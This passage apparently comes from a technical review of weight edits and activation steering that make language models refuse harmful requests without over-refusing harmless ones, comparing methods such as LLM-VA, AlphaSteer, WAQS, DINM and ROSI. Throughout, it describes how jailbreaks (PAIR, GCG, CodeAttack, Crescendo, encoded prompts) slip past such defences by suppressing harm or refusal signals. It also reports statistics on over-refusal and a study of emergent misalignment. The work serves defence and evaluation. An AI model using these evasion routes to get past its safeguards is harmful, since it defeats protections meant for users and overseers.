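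On average, the LLM-VA edit lowered attack success by 18.5 percentage points and over-refusal by 22.0. The main measure was the F1 score, which here combines the share of harmless requests that the model answers with the share of its answers that go to harmless requests. LLM-VA raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.77. AlphaSteer, the best of the other methods, scored about 0.69, only slightly above the 0.67 that a model would get by answering every request. LLM-VA had the highest F1 in 8 of the 12 models. The edited models kept 95.9% of their original performance on six ability tests, but only 91.6% on mathematics.

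The gains were much smaller on five datasets not used to compute the edit, where average F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.73. The table shows, in percent, attack success on AdvBench and over-refusal on the other two datasets for four of the models.

| Model | AdvBench | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 → 7.7 | 48.2 → 46.9 | 16.6 → 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4 → 27.3 | 7.3 → 37.3 | 3.9 → 10.5 |
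| Phi-4 4B | 0.6 → 0.6 | 58.8 → 18.7 | 17.7 → 11.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2 → 4.8 | 40.3 → 51.9 | 7.2 → 11.1 |

Phi-4 clearly improved. Llama became less cautious and Mistral more cautious, so the edit mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other in these two models. Qwen3 got worse on all three datasets. Across all 12 models, over-refusal on XSTest fell in seven and rose in five. Zhang and colleagues partly blame inconsistent definitions of harm, since nearly half of OR-Bench's harmless prompts could count as harmful by some criteria.

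### AlphaSteer and the null space

AlphaSteer tries to protect harmless requests by confining its changes to directions in which harmless activations have almost no component. If the columns of a matrix B are the activations for harmless prompts, the directions perpendicular to all of them form its null space. A change that responds only to those directions has no effect on any of the recorded prompts. The harmless-prompt penalty in the earlier regression would have the same effect if its weight were infinite.

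Sheng and colleagues recorded B from 14,000 harmless prompts. To find the null space, they computed the eigenvectors of BBᵀ. An eigenvalue near zero means harmless activations barely extend along its eigenvector. With so many prompts, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so they treated a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues, typically the smallest 60%, as zero. They combined the corresponding eigenvectors into a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of an activation that lies in their span and removes the rest.

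The matrix from their regression, G, then turns what is left of a malicious prompt's activation into a refusal vector r. While the model runs, AlphaSteer replaces each activation h in the chosen layers with

h′ = h + λGPh

where λ sets the strength. For a typical harmless prompt, Ph is close to zero, so the activation hardly changes.

#### Jailbreaks that resemble harmless text

The same property limits the defence. Suppose harmless activations vary only in their first entry, so P keeps only the second. If a plain harmful request has the activation (3, 2), the regression learns to map (0, 2) to the full refusal vector. A jailbreak with the activation (3, 0.2) then gets a tenth of that vector, and one with the activation (3, 0) gets none. Raising λ adds more of the vector to the first jailbreak, but also to any harmless prompt with a small nonzero second entry.

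Sheng and colleagues found larger gains in two other models than in Llama 3.1 8B. With AlphaSteer, the average share of jailbreaks resisted rose from 21% to 97% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 25% to 98% in Gemma 2 9B. The share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell by only one to three percentage points across the three models, whereas a constant refusal vector reduced it from 92% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Cipher, an attack that hides the request by encoding it. Llama resisted 63% of these prompts with AlphaSteer, compared with 100% with the constant vector. The constant vector's score may be inflated, because steering with it sometimes produced gibberish in reply to encoded text, and the judge could only choose between "reject" and "jailbreak".

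AlphaSteer did less well in independent tests. In Canesse and colleagues' experiment, Llama with AlphaSteer stopped answering many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, mainly those that shared their structure. Mistral 7B with AlphaSteer still answered 95.8% of these prompts, but its MMLU score fell by 10.3 points. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a rival method and reports that AlphaSteer had worse trade-offs than that method in three models.

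One likely reason is that the null space protects only the kinds of harmless prompt that went into B. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on ordinary tasks improved steadily as more harmless activations were used. However, adding more prompts of the same kind would not protect a format missing from the sample.

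#### Folding it into the weights

AlphaSteer is a run-time method, although its formula has no threshold. The new activation is (I + λGP)h, a fixed matrix times the old one. Weights can store this kind of change, but h is the whole residual stream, and part of it reaches the next layer through the skip connection, which has no weight matrix to edit.

An engineer could instead fit G and P to the output of one block and replace that block's write matrix W with (I + λGP)W. This would steer only what the block adds to the residual stream, so it would need its own tests.

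*Steer2Edit* includes the closest published test. It adapts AlphaEdit, which applies a null-space constraint to weight edits that correct facts, by using harmful prompts as the inputs to change and Alpaca prompts as the inputs to protect. Editing one MLP about a third of the way through Llama 2 7B raised refusal of jailbreaks by only 0.4%. *Steer2Edit* concludes that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour, but the small gain could also be due to editing only one layer. DELMAN edited two layers and lowered attack success sharply, but instead of a null-space constraint it used a less strict penalty on changes to how the model processes ordinary text.

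### WAQS

Zhu and Khalili look for a push that depends on the input but is still simple enough to store in the weights. They train a classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts with a quadratic score,

f(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + c

where x is a block's output and A is a symmetric matrix. A quadratic score can draw a curved boundary between the two sets. To move an activation toward the harmful side, where the model tends to refuse, they follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

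x′ = x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw

The push 2Ax + w varies with x, but the change is affine, so an engineer can fold it into the block's write matrix and bias. Zhu and Khalili prove that no smooth score more complex than a quadratic has this property. A full matrix A would have about 17 million entries in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, so they restrict A to low rank. Their rank-one version has 12,289 parameters in total. As with AlphaSteer, exact folding works for a block's output but not for the residual stream.

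#### An input-dependent push can still hit harmless requests

If the activations in each set form a bell-shaped cloud, the push is a pull toward the centre of the harmful cloud minus a pull toward the centre of the harmless one. Each pull is stronger when its cloud is narrower. In one dimension, with the harmless cloud centred at 0 and the harmful cloud at 4, the push is

(4 − x)/(harmful variance) + x/(harmless variance)

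| Activation x | Push, harmful variance 1, harmless variance 4 | Push, harmful variance 4, harmless variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, typical harmless request | 4 | 1 |
| 2, halfway between | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4, typical harmful request | 1 | 4 |

When the activations for harmful prompts are less spread out than those for harmless prompts, the edit shifts the harmless ones most, because they start farthest from the harmful ones. The formula is designed to move activations into the harmful region, and nothing in it limits how much it changes harmless prompts. An engineer can compute the size of the shift for both sets of prompts before editing and check which is larger.

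#### Safety results

Zhu and Khalili tested refusal on Llama 2 7B with three automated jailbreak attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent and MMLU accuracy.

| Steering method | GCG | TAP | GPTFuzz | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, rank one | 9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 47.3 |
| Linear classifier | 10 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 47.3 |
| Difference of means | 10 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 47.2 |
| Spherical steering | 0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 46.9 |

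The differences are small, and without a result for the unedited model they do not show how much protection any of the methods added. The evidence for making the push depend on the input is stronger for truthfulness. Replacing the push with its average over the training prompts lowered the share of answers judged both true and informative from 20.4% to 13.5%. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for refusal.

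They also did not use an over-refusal benchmark. To choose the strength of the edit, they compared the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words at the start of answers to harmless instructions, and required the natural logarithm of the refusal-to-compliance ratio to stay between −13 and −12. Even at −12, a refusal word is only about six millionths as likely as a compliance word, so the edited model should rarely refuse instructions like these. This is weak evidence about how it handles harmless requests that look risky.

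### How the harm signal can fail

All three methods depend on something in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Method | Signal of harm | When a jailbreak can succeed | When over-refusal can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-VA | The block's output along v_b | The prompt looks safe along v_b | A harmless prompt has the wording of harmful ones |
| AlphaSteer | The part of the activation outside common harmless directions | The prompt stays within those directions | A harmless prompt is of a kind missing from B |
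| WAQS | Position relative to the harmful and harmless clouds | The push is weak or reversed at that position | The push is strong in the harmless cloud |

LLM-VA relies most directly on a classifier. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found that their classifiers, also mainly linear SVMs, learned phrasing instead of harm. LLM-VA's fitting data includes harmless prompts that provoke refusals. This should make the classifier rely less on alarming words, but LLM-VA's uneven results on new datasets suggest that the problem remains. Zhang and colleagues add that tying answers to the safety signal gives attackers a new target, since a prompt that manipulates the signal could bypass the edit.

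AlphaSteer may respond to the form of a jailbreak as well as to harm. Half of the 2,000 malicious prompts in its regression came from a jailbreak collection, so the matrix could learn to respond to personas and unusual formats. That would help explain why it worked well against PAIR, an attack that suppresses the harm signal, and why Llama refused harmless prompts with a suspicious structure.

With WAQS, the curved boundary did not improve recognition of harm: the rank-one classifier, which uses it, was 88.9% accurate on test prompts, compared with 92.9% for the linear classifier. The harmless test prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which are easier to distinguish from harmful requests than XSTest questions are.

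The choice of layer may also affect how well the signal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones that look risky. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted activations from Llama 2 7B and found that the two kinds of prompt were distinguishable at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues found better separation in later layers. Both findings can be true, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a boundary that a classifier finds in the full space. An engineer can find out which layers separate the prompts best in a particular model by testing each layer's signal on new prompts of both kinds.

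Among weight edits, LLM-VA has the best evidence, since it was tested on both jailbreaks and over-refusal in 12 models. AlphaSteer preserved answers to XSTest better in its own tests, but those tests used only run-time steering. WAQS can store an input-dependent push, but there is little evidence so far that the edited model still answers harmless requests.

### A minimum set of checks

An engineer should run each check on the model before and after the edit, using the same prompts and settings:

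1. **Ordinary instructions.** A few hundred everyday requests reveal a general increase in refusals.
2. **Harmless requests with alarming words.** XSTest is suitable if the engineer includes its harmful counterparts and reports each question type separately.
3. **Harmless neighbours of the fitting prompts.** Some should keep the harmful words and others the structure, as in PatchBench. This separates overreaction to vocabulary from overreaction to form.
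4. **Harmless prompts in jailbreak formats.** Roleplay, fiction, program code and encoded text all have legitimate uses, and XSTest covers them poorly.
5. **Ability tests with written answers.** Mathematics or programming problems can expose refusals and broken text that a multiple-choice test misses.

The results also need a margin of error. If a model refuses 10% of 250 prompts, the 95% margin is about ±4 percentage points, and with 50 prompts it is about ±8. A person should also check a sample of the judge's labels. When Canesse and colleagues had people label 202 answers, their automated judge matched 92.6% of the human labels but missed 11 of the 78 refusals, so it would tend to underestimate over-refusal.

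## Testing the edit on prompts it was not computed from

An edit can turn every fitting prompt into a refusal, leave harmless requests alone and still fail against the next jailbreak someone writes. Only held-out prompts can reveal this, and some are much harder tests than others. A new question inside a familiar jailbreak differs only a little from the fitting prompts, while an attacker who knows how the edit works can search for whatever it misses. The tests form a ladder:

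| Rung | Test prompts | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New questions | Different harmful requests, with the same attack or lack of one as in fitting | The edit depends on particular topics |
| 2. New attack families | Jailbreaks that work in a different way | The edit depends on the wording of one attack |
| 3. New languages and formats | Translated requests, or requests written as code, tables or forms | The edit depends on ordinary English chat |
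| 4. Long conversations and tool use | Harm that builds up over several turns or arrives in a tool's output | The edit works only at the end of a short prompt |
| 5. Adaptive attackers | Attacks that someone designs with knowledge of the edit | The edit blocks one route and leaves others open |

The order is approximate, since an edit may work better on a new language than on a new kind of jailbreak. At every level, the engineer also needs the unedited model's results and a set of harmless prompts in the same form. Otherwise, an edit that makes the model refuse everything in Bengali, or every roleplay, would get a perfect score.

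### DINM's measures for the first two rungs

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a good template for the first two rungs. It introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark built from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts, which are texts that surround a question to make a model answer it. After each edit, the paper varies the question and the attack prompt separately. This gives one measure of success on the original prompt and four measures of "defence generalisation".

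They used the measures to test their own method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). Each DINM edit starts from a single jailbreak prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer. The method finds the layer where the activations for the two answers are farthest apart. It then trains that layer's MLP write matrix for a few steps to make the safe answer more likely, with a penalty for changing the reply to an ordinary question. DINM is related to the formula-based edits but is not one of them, because it uses the activation difference only to choose the layer and computes the change by gradient training.

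The table gives the percentage of safe answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. FT-L is an older editing method that also trains a single layer.

| Question | Attack prompt | Unedited | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 44.4 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| Same | None | 84.3 | 89.7 | 95.6 |
| New | Same | 46.6 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Same | New | 22.0 | 47.5 | 77.3 |
| New | New | 21.2 | 38.8 | 77.5 |

With the original attack prompt, the two methods are practically tied, even on new questions, so testing with that prompt alone gives no reason to prefer DINM. With a new attack prompt and a new question, DINM produces twice as many safe answers as the other method.

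Part of DINM's success, however, comes from a sentence it adds to the end of every request, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable. Wang and colleagues tested the sentence and the tuning separately. The table gives the percentage of safe answers when both the question and the attack prompt are new.

| Model | Neither | Sentence only | Tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 77.5 |
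| Mistral 7B | 48.7 | 74.8 | 60.6 | 93.6 |

In both models, adding the sentence alone had a larger effect than tuning alone. A test of an edit should therefore include the edited model without added instructions and the unedited model with them.

Tuning a random layer instead of the selected one lowered the average over all five measures from 88.6% to 80.3% in Llama and from 96.6% to 67.9% in Mistral. The edit also made the models prone to repeating themselves and lowered accuracy on a test of factual questions from 55.2% to 53.4% in Llama and from 51.2% to 47.5% in Mistral. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, an edited model would typically apologise and say that it had no opinions. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to overfitting.

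SafeEdit draws its new attacks from the same 48 prompts as the first, so a new attack may work in much the same way. A stricter test would sort the attacks into families and hold out a whole family. Results for ROSI, the rank-one edit that adds a refusal direction to every write matrix, show how much the kind of prompt can matter within a single benchmark. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested it on WildGuardTest, which contains both plain and adversarial harmful requests. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the edit cut the success rate of plain requests from 20.9% to 7.3%, but that of adversarial ones only from 48.1% to 38.0%. The 3B model showed a similar gap. In the 7B model, the adversarial rate fell almost as steeply as the plain one, from 36.2% to 7.7%, which would have been hard to predict from the smaller models' results.

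### Errors in judging the answers

All these percentages depend on who or what labels the answers. The easiest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every other answer as a successful attack. Si and colleagues used it in their comparison of training-free methods, and some of their results show how it can mislead.

SEA-B, one of the methods tested, steers activations to reduce social bias. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 90.5% to 7%, and two jailbreak attacks each succeeded 99% of the time. But the model was probably writing mostly unusable text, since its score for ordinary conversation also fell, from 7.5 to 1.0 out of 10. A phrase search counts such text as a successful attack because it contains no apology, so these figures may overstate how much safety training the model lost.

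The phrase search can also mistake an answer for a refusal. SAGE is a prompt that tells the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering it. With SAGE, Mistral 7B appeared to refuse every harmless XSTest question, yet it scored 9.1 out of 10 for ordinary conversation. The model may have refused them all, or the search may have mistaken the wording of its safety judgement for a refusal.

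Model judges make different mistakes. Ball and colleagues used Llama 3 and Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, to measure how often jailbreaks succeeded. For one type of jailbreak on Qwen1.5 14B, the measured success rate was 85.5%, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had often just repeated the harmful question. They dropped that jailbreak for this model and checked the main steering results by hand.

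Wang and colleagues trained their own classifier on human-labelled answers because existing classifiers did poorly on SafeEdit, and it was about 97% accurate. That figure applies to answers like those in its training data, but an edit can change how a model writes, so the hand-checked sample should include answers from both the original and the edited model on every rung. A classifier that is accurate on English refusals may be much less accurate on Bengali or program code, and its errors would look like a failure of the edit to generalise.

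### Shared and differing jailbreak mechanisms

Whether an edit works on types of jailbreak it was not computed from depends largely on what different jailbreaks have in common inside the model. If they all shift the activations in the same way, an edit that counters one should counter the others.

Ball and colleagues make the best case for testing an edit on prompts it was not computed from, in the version of their study published at EACL 2026. They reran jailbreaks that had already worked on the model while subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak at a middle layer. They tested each vector on its own type of jailbreak and on all the others.

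The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The rate without steering is 100% by construction. The middle column is for vectors with the harmfulness direction removed.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same, without harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
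| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |

Transfer was nearly complete. The vector for GCG's adversarial suffixes stopped every jailbreak of every type in the three models for which the researchers computed it. In most models, removing the harmfulness direction from the vector also removed much of its effect (middle column), so many jailbreaks seem to work partly by making a request look less harmful to the model. MPT is an exception, and even in the other models, what remained of the vector did better than a random one, so there must be other shared components.

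The vector is the same for every token, so an engineer could store this steering as a bias in the weights, but the edit would make some models less accurate. Steering lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by up to 16 percentage points in Qwen, compared with at most 2.8 in Vicuna and MPT. The Llama results are based on only 37 successful jailbreaks per model, because these models resisted most of the other attempts.

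The harmfulness and refusal signals that Chua and colleagues measured in July 2026 suggest the opposite. DAN suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack suppressed both. As a result, activations on CodeAttack prompts were close to those on harmless prompts.

The differences affected HARC, the paper's training method, in practice. HARC fine-tunes a model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. It uses gradient training, but it aims to strengthen the same link between harm and refusal as many weight edits do. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training. The PAP attack rewrites requests to be more persuasive, and the DeepInception attack places them in nested fiction.

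| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 → 6.0 | 74.8 → 14.0 |
| PAP | 65.5 → 1.0 | 72.8 → 4.0 |
| DeepInception | 24.5 → 1.0 | 63.7 → 1.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 → 29.0 | 41.7 → 34.0 |

The average success rate of the four attacks fell from 43% to 9% in Llama, but the method nearly failed on CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues explain that their method can amplify a signal only where one exists, and CodeAttack leaves almost none. A weight edit whose strength is proportional to a harm signal has the same limitation. But in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, HARC lowered CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the limitation may be less severe in larger models.

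The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks that encode the request with a cipher and did not test CodeAttack, so their sample contained fewer of the attacks most likely to behave differently. They also worked mainly at middle layers, where the harm and refusal directions that Chua and colleagues measured were most alike. A harmfulness vector from a middle layer may therefore have a large refusal component, and jailbreaks that suppress different signals could look alike at those layers.

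An edit computed from jailbreaks written in ordinary language seems likely to transfer to other jailbreaks of that kind, but much less likely to transfer to disguised requests. An engineer can test this by holding out each attack family in turn, computing the edit from the others, and testing it on the held-out family. The result for the family where the edit performs worst is more informative than the average.

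### Languages, conversations and adaptive attackers

Testing an edit on a new language requires that the prompts used to fit it exclude that language. The tests of Sparse Weight Editing did not meet this condition. In a test of ROSI that did, a direction computed from English prompts made the model refuse more Arabic requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) identifies the layers that carry safety features in a model for a widely used language and transplants them into a model for a less common one. This improved safety on a multilingual jailbreak benchmark and preserved general ability. Moving whole layers changes far more weights than a rank-one edit, so the result is weak evidence about whether a single direction would transfer as well.

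Long conversations are a problem for these edits because most of the edits rely on activations from the end of a short prompt. After ten turns, the activation at the same position also reflects the earlier messages, so an edit whose strength depends on the input may push less or in a different direction. Chua and colleagues note that Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful request gradually over several turns, gets past even strong defences based on a model's internal representations. A simple test is to make the same request in the first message, after several harmless exchanges, and split across several messages.

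A model that can use tools to send messages or run code might apologise and still carry out the request, or carry it out without writing anything that a judge would recognise as compliance. The evaluator therefore has to record the tool calls and check whether they would have caused harm. Some test requests should arrive in a web page or file that the model reads, because the prompts used to compute the edit may have contained harmful requests only in the user's turn.

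The last level of testing requires attacks aimed at the edit itself. Si and colleagues generated jailbreaks with GCG and AutoDAN, then measured how well these prompts transferred to models with each defence. A low success rate in such a test may mean only that the old prompts no longer fit the model. GCG's suffixes seem especially fragile, since even an edit keyed to ordinary words made them fail almost completely in the DELMAN control experiment. Running the attack's search again on the edited model is a better test. A fully adaptive attacker also uses knowledge of the direction, layers or classifier that the defence depends on. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against such attackers and consider this necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. Liang and colleagues suggest that Sparse Weight Editing might resist adaptive jailbreaks better if it covered several layers,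 but leave this to future work.

### How reducing over-refusal can weaken jailbreak resistance

Standard checks can miss a serious loss of safety. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, showed this for steering methods that make models less likely to refuse harmless requests. They distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which an intervention changes only what it should:

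- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: closely related behaviour stays the same, such as refusal of plain harmful requests.
- Robust specificity: that related behaviour also holds when the prompts change, for example under a jailbreak.

None of the 12 earlier steering papers and benchmarks they reviewed had measured the third kind.

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each method to 256 examples, including some in which the model correctly refused a harmful request. They then combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts and had Llama Guard 2 judge the answers. The table shows percentages before and after difference-of-means steering.

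| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The third column of results is alarming, although the first two would satisfy most evaluators. All five methods made all four models less safe under jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Partial orthogonalisation was designed to protect true refusals by removing only the part of the over-refusal direction that is perpendicular to the true refusal direction, but it still reduced safety by 9 to 25 points. The 2,500 jailbreak prompts reuse the same 100 requests and 25 attacks, so they provide much less evidence than 2,500 independent tests would, but the agreement between models makes chance an unlikely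 explanation.

Goyal and Daumé offer a plausible reason. In a plot of activations from Qwen, harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A change that makes the model answer more requests in that region will also make it answer the jailbreaks. The plot shows only two of several thousand dimensions, so there may still be a direction that separates jailbreaks from harmless requests.

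These experiments applied the changes at run time, but storing them in the weights would make the weakness permanent. This risk applies most directly to edits such as LLM-VA that try to reduce both over-refusal and jailbreaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, LLM-VA showed a related trade-off, reducing over-refusal on XSTest but increasing compliance with harmful AdvBench requests. An engineer should rerun the jailbreak tests after every adjustment that makes a model more willing to answer, even if it still refuses plain harmful requests.

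### Prompts compared with steering

Si and colleagues compared defensive prompts, activation steering and methods that adjust word probabilities during decoding, using the same test prompts and the same models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their ranking does not include weight edits, because the only one in their survey, ProFS, targets toxic language.

The table shows selected results for Mistral 7B in percent, except conversation quality, which is out of 10. Goal prioritisation is a prompt with a short policy and two worked examples. The refusal vector is a constant vector computed from a difference of means. ROSE compares the model's word probabilities under a normal prompt and under one that encourages bad behaviour, and avoids words that the second prompt makes more likely.

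| Defence | Plain harmful requests refused | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Harmless XSTest refused | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | 90.0 | 10.0 | 61.0 | 23 | 7.8 |
| Goal prioritisation | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38 | 8.9 |
| Refusal vector | 75.0 | 39.0 | 10.5 | 19 | 5.6 |
| ROSE | 82.5 | 18.0 | 25.5 | 12 | 7.2 |

Prompts gave the best protection overall but increased over-refusal. One of them, goal prioritisation, also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 55.6% to 32.8%. Steering with the refusal vector protected less well than goal prioritisation against both GCG and AutoDAN, and it damaged conversation more. It hardly helped in Llama 3.1 8B, where GCG's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 49.5% and AutoDAN's rose from 71.0% to 77.0%.

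Steering was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers took the refusal vector's layer and strength from earlier work instead of tuning them for each model, and steering is sensitive to both. Another steering method, SEA-T, worked with Llama 2 7B but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's conversation scores to the minimum, even after some adjustment for the larger model. An edit's settings may not transfer to new models, just as its effects may not transfer to new prompts.

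Combining the defences did not remove the trade-off. Si and colleagues rate one combination of a safety prompt, steering and decoding as the best overall for Llama 2 7B. It cut GCG's success rate from 39.5% to 25.0%, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 40% to 83%. That makes it a poor choice for a developer who cares about over-refusal.

The ranking sets a demanding standard for weight edits, because the constant refusal vector, the method closest to a simple edit, performed worse than a well-written prompt. Edits with selected components or input-dependent strength might do better, but they would need to be tested on the same prompts as goal prioritisation to show this.

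### Three edits that failed to remove a persona

A model may also keep an unwanted behaviour that an edit was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied its cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tried to remove it with weight edits.

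Nadaf looked for directions that the model uses to represent what kind of person the speaker is. The model processed the same response after each of two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. The leading directions were similar across four subjects, including medicine and code.

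When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, which had received no bad training, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the activations of a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

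The three weight edits, all made after fine-tuning, did worse:

1. The first tried to separate the model's general disposition to behave badly from its ability to portray a bad character on request, and to remove only the disposition. The ability fell more than the disposition did.
2. The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes made by fine-tuning. That component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
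3. The third projected the persona directions out of the write matrices, much as ProFS does with toxic directions.

Nadaf tested the third edit by adding the persona directions back to the activations in increasing doses. The behaviour returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, whereas a larger dose should have been necessary if the edit had removed it. When Nadaf recomputed the persona directions from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. A prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected also brought back some of the tendency, although this test used only one dose.

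Nadaf limits the conclusion to one type of edit because all three edits treated the activation directions as outputs of the write matrices and changed those outputs. The resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The changes made by fine-tuning were concentrated in a different set of weight directions, roughly a hundred times more strongly than chance. Blocking changes along those directions during training reduced the tendency toward misalignment, but Nadaf never edited them after training. Such an edit might work even though the other three failed.

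The measurements are another reason for caution. Nadaf did not have a judge read answers from the models with these three edits, and instead calculated a margin:

margin = average log probability of misaligned answers − average log probability of aligned answers

The margin can detect small changes in tendency, but it can also move without any visible change in behaviour. If the probability of a misaligned answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its natural logarithm rises by 4.6, yet users will still almost never see that answer. The judge in this study could give any alignment score from 0 to 100 but used only about ten values, so the share of answers below the cut-off of 30 depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score. All the results come from one model and one fine-tuning method.

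None of the three edits was meant to add refusal, so their failure does not mean that ROSI or DELMAN would fail. The dose test is still useful for edits that are meant to add it. An engineer can measure, before and after the edit, how strong a push against refusal it takes to bring back harmful answers. If the edit has not increased the required strength, the extra refusals on benchmark prompts may be easy to lose.

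### The highest rung for each method

The following table orders eight methods by the hardest kind of test in their main experiments, regardless of how well they did. Automated attacks such as GCG count as new attack families because they can succeed even when the attacker knows nothing about the edit. Sparse Weight Editing is on the first rung because its fitting data covered all the test languages. The table includes DINM and the Safety Operator for comparison, because DINM relies on gradient training and the Safety Operator optimises an instruction without changing the weights.

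| Method | Highest rung | Model sizes | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Operator | 1, new questions | 1B and 4B | Attack success 13.8% → 10.0% in Gemma 3 1B, compared with the original instruction |
| Sparse Weight Editing | 1, new questions in languages used for fitting | 0.5B to 7B | Attack success 25.7% → 8.9% in Qwen2.5 3B |
| LLM-VA | 1, new datasets | 3B to 15B | Average F1 score 0.70 → 0.73 on five new datasets |
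| DINM | 2, new attack prompts | 7B | Safe answers 21.2% → 77.5% in Llama 2, including the effect of the added sentence |
| DELMAN | 2, new attack families | 7B | PAIR success on AdvBench 75% → 5% in Vicuna |
| *Steer2Edit* | 2, new attack families | 7B to 70B | Jailbreaks refused 49.9% → 88.2% in Llama 2 7B |
| ROSI | 3, new language | 0.5B to 32B | Arabic requests refused 34.6% → 77.8% in Yi 6B, with an English direction |
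| Weight rescaling | 4, several turns, for honesty only | 1B to 8B | More honest answers in two of four models, slightly fewer in the other two |

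## Repairing fine-tuned models and checking that the repair lasts

Developers often fine-tune a chat model that someone else has safety-trained, and the new version may refuse fewer harmful requests even if the new data are harmless. A weight edit could restore refusal without repeating the safety training, but the repair also has to last through later changes to the model.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

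A fine-tuned model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to distinguish these cases. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, from five families, on five harmless datasets. Most runs used LoRA and 1,600 examples.

How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca's general instructions weakened it in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, raising harmful compliance by a median of 22 percentage points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2. General instructions probably have a larger effect because they train a model to begin answering whatever it is asked. Training all the weights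 instead of LoRA's small matrices did more damage, and one version of Llama 3.1 8B went from complying with 0.7% of harmful requests to 84%.

The researchers applied each original model's harm probes unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. For each probe, they measured d′, the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before, so a value of 1 means no loss. The table gives medians.

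| What the probe reads | Versions that kept refusal | Versions with weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, at the request's last token | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harm, at the template's last token | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Harm, at the template's last token, with a refitted probe | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Length of the request, at the template's last token | 0.72 | 0.58 |

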